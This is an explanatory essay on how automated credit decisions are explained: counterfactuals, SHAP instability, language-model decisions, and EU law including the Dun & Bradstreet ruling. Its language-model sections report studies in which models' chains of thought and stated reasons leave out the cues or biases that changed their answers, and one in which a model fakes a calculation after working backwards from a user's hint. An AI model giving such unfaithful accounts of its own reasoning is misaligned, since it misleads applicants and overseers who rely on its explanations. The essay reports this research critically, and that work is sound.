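Which of these is "nearest" depends on the definition of d, since euros and years have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the factor's median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical person is from the middle of the population. Suppose this is 8,000 euros for income and three years for the address. The rise to 48,000 euros then has a distance of 20/8 = 2.5, the longer stay 5/3 ≈ 1.7, and the combination 8/8 + 1/3 ≈ 1.3, so the combination is nearest. If the deviation for the address were five years, the longer stay would be nearest, at 1.0 against 1.2 for the combination. The recommended distance doesn't work for missed payments if more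 than half of the customers have none, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by it. The developer then has to choose another scale, which may determine whether the applicant is told about the missed payment.

The three researchers showed why the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a plain squared distance produced an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The recommended distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. For the two black students in the sample, the suggested changes included being white, which revealed that the predictions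 depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, an applicant who is told that a clean payment record would have been enough learns nothing about the points for the address.

All three single-change explanations are true, but the applicant would respond differently to each. An applicant told about the missed payment would check the records, and would discover the mistake if the payment belongs to someone else. One told about the address would have to wait five years. One told about the income would have to earn 20,000 euros more, and most people would give up. Someone at the supplier has to decide which explanation to send, and a supplier that dislikes complaints about its data could truthfully mention only the income. Wachter and colleagues saw that a single counterfactual could be too narrow, and recommended offering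 several different ones. That helps, but a model with 20 factors can have hundreds of true counterfactuals, and somebody still has to select the few that go into the letter.

### Influence on the score and causes in the world

Suppose the applicant follows the advice about income by moving to another city for a job that pays 48,000 euros. The new score is 50 + 18 − 10 + 0 − 10 = 48, and the company refuses again. The counterfactual was true for an applicant who earned more at the same address, but this applicant also moved.

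The counterfactual method deliberately leaves out a causal model of how one factor affects another. Wachter and colleagues argue that such models are very hard to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals without them, for instance to look for mistakes in their data. This defence is convincing for mistakes, because if the missed payment belongs to someone else, the supplier can delete it without changing anything else about the applicant. A counterfactual is much less reliable as advice on how to live.

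An attribution shows how a factor affected the score, but it doesn't explain why people fail to pay. The −13 for the address means that the short stay lowered the score. Long stays may go with reliable payment only because older and wealthier people move less often. In that case, the applicant could raise the score by staying at the same address without becoming more likely to pay.

Correlated factors cause a further problem, even for someone who only wants to understand the model. Two suppliers might both store an applicant's time at the address twice, once in years and once in months. One supplier's formula awards 2 points per year and ignores the months, while the other's awards a sixth of a point per month and ignores the years. Every real applicant gets the same score from both, but SHAP attributes the effect entirely to the years in the first formula and entirely to the months in the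 second. This happens because SHAP tests the model on impossible applicants, such as one whose time at the address is both one year and sixty months. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a class of step-shaped models in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* If two factors always coincide, the SHAP values give no information about how the model treats real cases beyond the prediction itself.

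A developer can avoid testing the model on impossible people by filling in only values that plausibly go with the ones already fixed. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but suggested assuming that factors are independent to simplify the calculation. Filling in only plausible values can, however, attribute part of a score to a factor the model never uses. If people in a certain postcode tend to have low incomes, fixing the postcode lowers the expected income and therefore the expected score, even though the formula doesn't include postcode. Both the applicant and the supplier could reasonably object to such a result.

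### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said that they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said that the methods often disagreed. They mostly meant that the methods gave different leading factors, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a factor helped or harmed. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

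The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across several types of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. These samples are small, and disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. The two rows of the table above differ because they were calculated to answer different questions. But a data scientist who picks a favourite method is also choosing which question to answer, probably without noticing.

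*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training the model so that different explanation methods agree more often about which factors produced its decisions. The developer can then decide how much disagreement to tolerate. But agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, since two methods can miss the same factor.

Explanations can disagree even when they come from a single method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model, the person and the prediction fixed and reran SHAP with a new random sample of background data. In one of their examples, a model refused a loan with high confidence. In the first run, the top factors were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

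The systematic tests covered two credit datasets, an income dataset and a diabetes dataset, with five runs per person and 100 people in each background sample. Results were least stable for a neural network designed for tables, tested on 45,000 records from the public credit dataset Give Me Some Credit. The leading factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same person. An improved sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. The same type of network gave far more stable results on the smaller credit dataset and the diabetes data, where the usual leading factor ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs.

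The factors' contributions changed little, and a standard measure of distance between explanations detected almost no instability. But when several factors have similar contributions, a small change is enough to reorder them, and the letter to the applicant will probably list them in order. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either, since for several models on the large credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones.

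Hwang and colleagues also tested a summary of the background data in place of a random sample. The results hardly varied from run to run, but they often differed from those computed with the full data. For a decision tree, the top three factors differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random sampling. A summary is effectively a different reference, so the supplier would get consistent explanations based on a comparison it had not intended.

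These findings fit poorly with the high ratings that SHAP sometimes receives. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability and LIME 1. They started with estimates from ChatGPT and revised them based on the literature. By stability they meant that similar people get similar explanations, which is different from the same person getting the same explanation twice. A company that chooses SHAP for its stability score may still report a different leading factor when it explains the same decision again.

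### What a reader can infer from a correct explanation

Even with an exact attribution, an applicant may not learn what they want to know, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods, including SHAP, whose numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference data, and which treat each factor separately if the model does. It proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a reader who uses such an attribution to infer how the model behaves near a particular case cannot in general do better than random guessing.

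In the phone contract example, suppose a model gives the same scores as the company's formula, except that the score dips slightly for incomes just above 28,000 euros and recovers before 30,000. SHAP still assigns −2 to income against either reference applicant, because it only uses the scores at the applicant's income and at the reference income. The applicant would conclude that earning a little more helps, but a raise of 500 euros would lower the score. A contribution of zero can also mislead. Against the reference applicant with one year at the address, time at the address contributes nothing, yet a stay of six years would reverse the refusal. Bilodeau and colleagues found the same mistaken inference in a medical study, which concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the survival results.

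The theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires the reader's inference to hold for every model in a class, including very odd ones. The inference may be much more reliable for a typical credit model. However, the researchers also found failures on average, both in theory for randomly drawn polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, as are questions about infinitesimally small changes, which simpler methods can answer. In other cases, the researchers recommend defining the exact question and then querying the model many times. For example, someone who wants to know the effect of a 500-euro raise can run the model with an income of 28,500 euros.

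Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether a reader learns anything from an explanation about the model beyond the prediction. They start with all the models that the reader considers possible and that give the applicant's actual score. Then they remove those for which the explanation would have been different. If the remaining models can still behave in every way the original ones could on practically any finite sample of other people, the explanation was uninformative.

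By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one factor value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each person in a finite sample into a region so small that it contains nobody who shares a value with the applicant. The tree can then give those people almost any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. The researchers obtain similar results for other common methods. An ordinary counterfactual, which names any point with a different outcome, is uninformative for unrestricted models. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest such point is informative, because it implies that the company would refuse everyone closer to the applicant. Practical software searches by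 trial and error and usually can't guarantee this. Providing more explanations doesn't help if their number is finite. The results hold even for suppliers who act in good faith.

The standard is strict because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and real evidence often just makes something more likely. It also measures knowledge about other cases, which the refused applicant may not care about. The statement that a clean payment record would have produced 50 points is certain, and it is useful to the applicant if the missed payment is an error. The result matters more when someone draws a wider conclusion, such as that anyone with a missed payment needs six years at one address. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) finds a related limit for challenges to a decision, which is that common explanations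 can at most expose an error somewhere near the person's case.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model computed. Measures of faithfulness also conflict, which makes it hard to identify unfaithful explanations and discard them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight measures and proves that two of them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's support for its decision falls when the factors named in the explanation are removed. Sufficiency measures how much support remains when only those factors are kept.

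An example from their paper shows the conflict. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Suppose one explanation names heavy credit use and another names late payments. Removing heavy credit use lowers the score by 4 and removing late payments lowers it by 3, so the first explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Heavy credit use alone adds nothing, while late payments alone add 3, so the second does better on sufficiency.

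Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2. A notice that lists the two largest contributions would then mention late payments and enquiries, although correcting the record of credit use would lower the risk more than correcting either of those. If that record were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that auditors should always use removal effects. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, removing one changes nothing, so a method based on single removals would attribute the penalty to neither. They think faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, and that auditors have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. That seems right, and it means that a supplier's claim to have "faithful" explanations is not very informative unless the supplier names the measure.

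### Readable models, stated references and repeated runs

Some researchers want high-stakes decisions to be made with models that people can read, instead of black-box models that have to be explained. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for this in 2019, and Günther and colleagues quote her verdict that explanations of black-box models can be "misleading and often wrong". Lundberg and Lee write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that complex models are often more accurate on large datasets. A supplier can check whether this holds for its own data by training a readable model on the same records and comparing the error rates.

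A readable model helps people only if they are able to see it. An *additive* model, for example, adds up a separate effect for each factor. The phone company's formula would be additive without the joint deduction, and SHAP would then give the missed payment −10 and the address −8 against the five-year reference, whatever order the factors were considered in. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values can be uninformative even for additive models, if the separate effects may be arbitrarily complicated. The supplier would therefore have to show the applicant the table of points for each factor as well as the resulting numbers. Suppliers who regard their formulas as trade secrets will resist this.

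Where the model remains secret or complex, the supplier can at least state the reference profile and justify it. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo that computes Shapley values against one approved reference profile, as in the phone example. The researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because applicants want to know why they fell short of approval rather than excellence. Official guidance on American credit law supports this choice, since one of its sample methods compares applicants with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score.

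This narrows the choice of reference but doesn't settle it. The reference with no missed payments and one year at the address scores 52, just above the line, and using it attributes nearly all of the difference in score to the missed payment. But someone with an income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and five years at the address scores exactly 50. Compared with that person, the missed payment contributes nothing, income contributes −2 and the address −18. An average of many applicants near the line is harder to manipulate than a single hand-picked person, and a supplier could publish how it selects those applicants before it refuses anyone.

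Repeated runs would deal with some of the randomness. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results from several runs, including how often each factor ranked first. Their SHAP calculations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, five runs for the refused applicant would take less than a minute. If the missed payment ranked first in three runs and the address in two, the supplier could honestly tell the applicant that both mattered but that it can't say which mattered more.

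## Decisions made with language models

Suppose the phone company drops its formula and asks applicants to describe their circumstances in a letter. It gives each letter to a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, with instructions to approve or refuse the application and give reasons. The applicant from the earlier example writes that they earn 28,000 euros, missed one payment while moving house and have lived at the new address for a year. The model returns a refusal and a paragraph about unstable finances.

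Unlike the three-factor formula, a letter given to a language model has no fixed list of factors. It still contains the income and the missed payment, but also the applicant's name, spelling and tone, and perhaps a remark about a sick parent. Any of these could affect the answer. A developer could treat every word as a factor and delete words to see whether the answer changes, but this produces letters nobody would write. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models sometimes go on predicting a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Yet deleting a comma can change an answer, as can giving the model the same letter again.

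Details that should be irrelevant have measurable effects on language models' output. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version. When told to consider the entire profile, all five gave the male versions a higher average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a follow-up with identical descriptive words, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they played a senior expert. These were older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages may not hold for current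 ones. The models' written recommendations also used more words about warmth and fewer about drive for the female versions, mostly in line with the descriptive words in the CV.

The company might have an employee make the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of a simulated AI with racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employee who copies the model's reasons into the refusal letter may never find out what influenced the recommendation.

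### Checking the reasons a model writes

Researchers call the model's paragraph about unstable finances a *self-explanation*. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, called a *chain of thought*. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it arrived at that answer. A reader can't tell whether the paragraph is accurate or merely resembles what people usually write when they refuse credit. People often find such explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

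Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer, but researchers can add an influence and check whether the model's text mentions it. They ask a question with and without a cue, and keep the cases in which the cue shifts the answer towards the one it suggests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. It then adds the sentence "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong" to each prompt. If the model now sides with the post's author but its reasoning discusses only the quarrel, the reasoning has left out something that probably changed the answer.

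Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six types of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Although these rates are low, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

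Young ran the same six types of cue on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are normally all an applicant would see. The exact rates also depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

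### Loan decisions and single refusals

These tests mostly use exam questions rather than decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a phone contract. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A separate language model first read a sample of applications and proposed attributes that might matter. For each attribute, software then produced pairs of applications that were meant to differ only in that attribute. The researchers recorded an unmentioned influence if the decisions shifted significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs with different outcomes.

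Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application indicated a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model reasoned that the applicant's debts were a decisive obstacle in one version but were outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in neither case, and in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same factual question under different conditions, its two chains of thought were almost as alike as when the answers agreed, though GPT-4o was an exception.

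Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved 4.8 percentage points more loans when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 more when the tone was formal. A model that reads letters from recent immigrants could put them at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. The direction of such effects is hard to predict. All the gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, whereas the salary estimates in the CV study favoured men. The company would therefore have to test its own model on the letters it receives.

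The method misses attributes that nobody proposes, and rewriting an application can change more than the intended attribute. The method also counts any discussion of an attribute's relevance as disclosure. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan, which counts as disclosure even though the statement would be false if the background affected the decision.

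Even a reliable result about thousands of loans doesn't show what happened to one applicant. The company could remove the missed payment from the letter and ask the model again, but a different answer might be due to chance, so it would have to run both versions many times. Suppose the model refuses the original letter in 70 runs out of 100 and the altered letter in 40. The missed payment then raised the risk of refusal by about 30 percentage points, but the company can't tell whether this particular refusal would have happened without it, which it could work out with the formula.

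In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) studied small models that rejected possible answers to quiz questions for reasons of the form "the profile does not mention X". Rastogi tested these reasons by adding X and asking again. In about 32% of the specific rejections, X was already in the text. In the largest of three experiments, adding a fact that really was missing changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a repetition with other models did not confirm this. If the phone company's model gives a missing employer as its reason, an employee should at least check whether the letter names one.

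### Explanations that help predict the model

Cue tests look for failures, so they say little about how useful an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also think that they will become less informative as newer models get harder to sway with planted cues. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they measure instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. A second model sees the first model's answer about one person and predicts its answer about a similar person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

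(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a score of 30%. The 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37% on data about topics including income, health, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider would lack, though any capable model could have written explanations that provided most of the benefit.

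Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, faced with a car about to hit four men, chose not to swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A company that sends out thousands of models' explanations of their own decisions would therefore give many applicants useful information and some a false account, without knowing which applicants had received which.

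### What researchers can trace inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of relying on its text. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, therefore builds a *replacement model*, which replaces parts of the original with more readable components called *features*. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For one prompt, an *attribution graph* shows how strongly the features influenced each other and the next word of the output. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that together perform a task.

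Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the user asked for a cosine that the model couldn't calculate and suggested an answer. The model's chain of thought looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion. Internal tracing can expose a false explanation, although here the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find.

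In work on CVs, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an internal pattern associated with expertise and showed that altering it changed models' hiring decisions. This is evidence that the models form an intermediate judgement about competence, but an applicant would still want to know which parts of the CV produced it.

These methods recover only part of a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Whatever the features miss is assigned to *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. In the best design, on average about 90% of the influence arriving at a node came from readable parts of the graph, but only 62% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through readable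 parts all the way. Losses compound along a path, so five steps that each preserve 90% leave 59%. The unreadable parts also matter, because removing error nodes severely disrupted the model in a study described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

An attribution graph also doesn't contain the rule that connects its parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can compute a model's output from the graph alone. For the phone company's old formula, such a graph might show strong influences from the missed payment and the address without showing that the two together trigger an extra deduction. Lindsey and colleagues also took as given how the model moves information between words, so they could not explain why it had picked up the user's suggestion. For the same reason, the company would be unable to explain why its model gave weight to one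 sentence in a letter.

A replacement model may also reach the same output as the original by a different route. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a mechanism missing from the replacement may still exist in the original. If researchers found no feature for religion, the company still couldn't promise that religion played no role. Barez and colleagues add that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and that detailed tracing can be too expensive to be practical for the largest models. Anthropic has released tracing software for popular models with downloadable parameters, but a company that rents a closed model can't use the software on it.

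Published findings can conflict as well. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues call for a shared platform for replications, criticism and negative results, guidelines based on experience with that platform, and a way to track the evidence behind each claim. They also suggest checks such as running a method on a randomised model, where it should find nothing. Until such standards exist, a court would have little basis for choosing between two experts who present different graphs of the same refusal.

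### Agents that act in several steps

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a database search or an email program, and choose its next step after seeing each result. The phone company's agent might query a credit agency, look up the address, read the letter and send the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects. It separates recommendation, decision and execution, which helps to establish whether the agent only suggested the refusal or also sent it.

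A log of the tool calls can be more useful to the applicant than any account of the model's internals. If the agent searched by name alone and retrieved someone else's missed payment, the log shows the mistake. But it doesn't show why the agent left out the date of birth or stopped after one database. Many agents write a few sentences before each call, but this is again chain of thought, which may leave out what influenced the choice.

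To trace the effect of the missed payment, the company could restart the agent from the database search with a clean record. The agent might then skip the address check or query a second agency, so the company would have to compare two whole sequences of steps. The missed payment may have affected the decision partly by changing what the agent looked up next. Ten steps with two options each allow 1,024 sequences, and each may vary between runs. The company would also need saved copies of the tool results, because the databases may have changed, and a test environment where the agent can't send another refusal.

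### What the company could tell the applicant

The company can truthfully tell the applicant what the model recommended, whether an employee reviewed the case, and what information the model received, including any records about the applicant. It can also report experiments on this letter, such as one in which removing the missed payment reduced refusals from 70 to 40 in 100 runs. It can pass on the model's paragraph about unstable finances if it labels the paragraph as generated text that may not reflect what influenced the result.

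The organisation should not write "we refused you because your finances are unstable" based only on the model's explanation. It also can't say that the applicant's name was irrelevant just because the model didn't mention it. If it has swapped the names on a thousand past letters and found no significant difference, it can say so, but that result describes applicants in general.

The company could give a firmer answer if it used the language model only to extract the income, missed payments and years at the address from the letter, and used the old formula to calculate the score. Young describes a related method, in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. The applicant could check the three extracted numbers, and the company could trace the score of 30 as before. But the formula would ignore the applicant's explanation that they missed the payment while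 moving house, and such explanations may be why the company asked for letters.

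## The individual's right to an explanation

A company that refuses someone a contract can usually give some truthful explanation, but it may prefer to say very little. EU law gives the person up to three rights to a fuller explanation, under the GDPR, the consumer credit rules and the AI Act. The GDPR right is the oldest and the only one that courts have interpreted in any detail.

### When the GDPR requires an explanation

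Rijo traces European limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea and entitled people to know the logic behind such decisions. The GDPR later required this information to be "meaningful", as Cotogni (2024) points out in *The explainability of automated decision-making*.

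Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

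Articles 13 to 15 require companies to inform people about the logic, significance and likely consequences of the processing, "at least" where Article 22 covers the decision. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as the score supplier does with the missed payment.

A company can't avoid these rules by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token review. If an employee at the phone company just approves every refusal the software proposes, the decision still counts as solely automated.

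The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 also arose from a request for an explanation. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The Court brought score suppliers within Article 22 by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, if the lender draws strongly on the result.

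A score supplier therefore needs an exception of its own. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* describes a German provision on scoring, but the Court seriously doubted that it was a valid authorisation. A supplier without an exception acts unlawfully even if it explains every score perfectly.

### The ten-euro contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which began with a phone contract much like the one in the running example. A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a ten-euro-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that trade secrets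 excused it from saying more than it already had.

D&B had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that D&B had already complied, even though the company had supplied nothing new. CK then asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to enforce the ruling.

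"Equal weighting" would be a poor explanation even if it were true. In the phone company's formula, a thousand euros of income adds one point and a missed payment subtracts ten, and there is no natural way to say whether a euro and a missed payment count equally. A supplier could give each factor the same maximum number of points and call the weights equal, but the applicant would still not learn that the missed payment accounted for 20 points of the refusal.

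In CK's case, the information also appeared to be wrong. The score that D&B sent her suggested very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford ten euros a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert named four kinds of information about CK's score, plus a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate.

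| The expert's list | In the running example | The Court of Justice's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data behind each factor | Income of 28,000 euros, one missed payment, one year at the address | The person must be able to understand which data the system used |
| Mathematical formula | The whole scoring formula | Insufficient by itself, and companies need not always disclose it |
| Value given to the person for each factor | −2, −10 and +2, and the joint deduction of 10 | No separate ruling |
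| Intervals within which different data get the same value | Any stay under two years triggers the joint deduction | No separate ruling, but showing how other data would have changed the result may suffice |
| Scores from the surrounding twelve months | Other applicants' scores under the same formula | An authority or court decides about other people's data and trade secrets |

The comparison scores would have given CK a powerful way to check the supplier's explanation. Someone who knew the general form of the phone company's formula, including the two-year limit, could work out all five of its point values from the data and scores of five sufficiently different applicants, then test whether the explanation matched the formula. A competitor could work out the values the same way, which gives a supplier reason to resist disclosing the scores.

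### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice of the EU started with the word "meaningful", which differs across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version uses a word meaning "useful", the Romanian one "relevant", and the Spanish one "significant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, as covering the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a specific result.

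The Court then considered why people need the information. They have a right to contest an automated decision, but they can't use it properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. Academics had disputed since 2017 whether there was a right to an explanation, and the Court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and what result it produced.

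The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the company can't omit the explanation because the system is complex. A supplier with a neural network therefore can't just hand over the parameters or say that nobody can understand them.

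In paragraph 62, the Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept as adequate an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, gives the example of a customer who asks whether the operator would have accepted them with one credit card fewer. The commentary contrasts this kind of explanation with information about how the score is computed, which the Austrian expert seems to have had in mind.

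The better reading is that the supplier has to identify the factors that decided the outcome and show roughly how they did so, but doesn't have to put an exact number on each one. It could probably comply without calculating Shapley values. The most relaxed reading would let the supplier list the three facts it used and say that a better payment history generally raises a score. The applicant would then know which data the system used, as paragraph 61 requires. But they would not know whether to dispute the missed payment or the points for their address, and the Court based the whole right on people's ability to contest a decision.

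A single counterfactual may still be too little, for example if the letter says only that an income of 48,000 euros would have been enough. The Court said that the national court "could" find such information sufficient, and it referred to the data taken into account, not to one item chosen by the company. A court that takes the purpose of the right seriously should reject such a letter.

The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), also reads the judgment strictly. Two weeks after the ruling, it warned the trade body for Austrian credit agencies that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and that companies had to address the person's individual case. It suggested that companies could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result, and reminded them that it could fine them for inadequate answers.

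### Checking the data and protecting trade secrets

The applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment needs to see the data more than the logic behind the decision. The Court dealt with the two separately. The general right of access in Article 15 lets people see their data and check whether it is correct, whether or not a decision was automated. It also covers any available information about where the data came from. The applicant can then have the error corrected under Article 16.

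The right of access covers data that a company generates itself, including a credit profile. If D&B had given the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see the operator's version. D&B also had to explain why its "actual" profiling led to a different result from the one it had told her about.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must be detailed enough for the person to verify that the decision was really based on it, because otherwise a company could send false information. The Court of Justice didn't grant such a right in general terms. Article 15 requires the company to describe the procedure it "actually applied", so an inaccurate description breaches the article, but the person may have no means of finding out that it is inaccurate.

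A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests of both sides and decides whether the person may see all or part of it. Secrecy can't justify withholding all information. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a state to decide the outcome of this balancing in advance.

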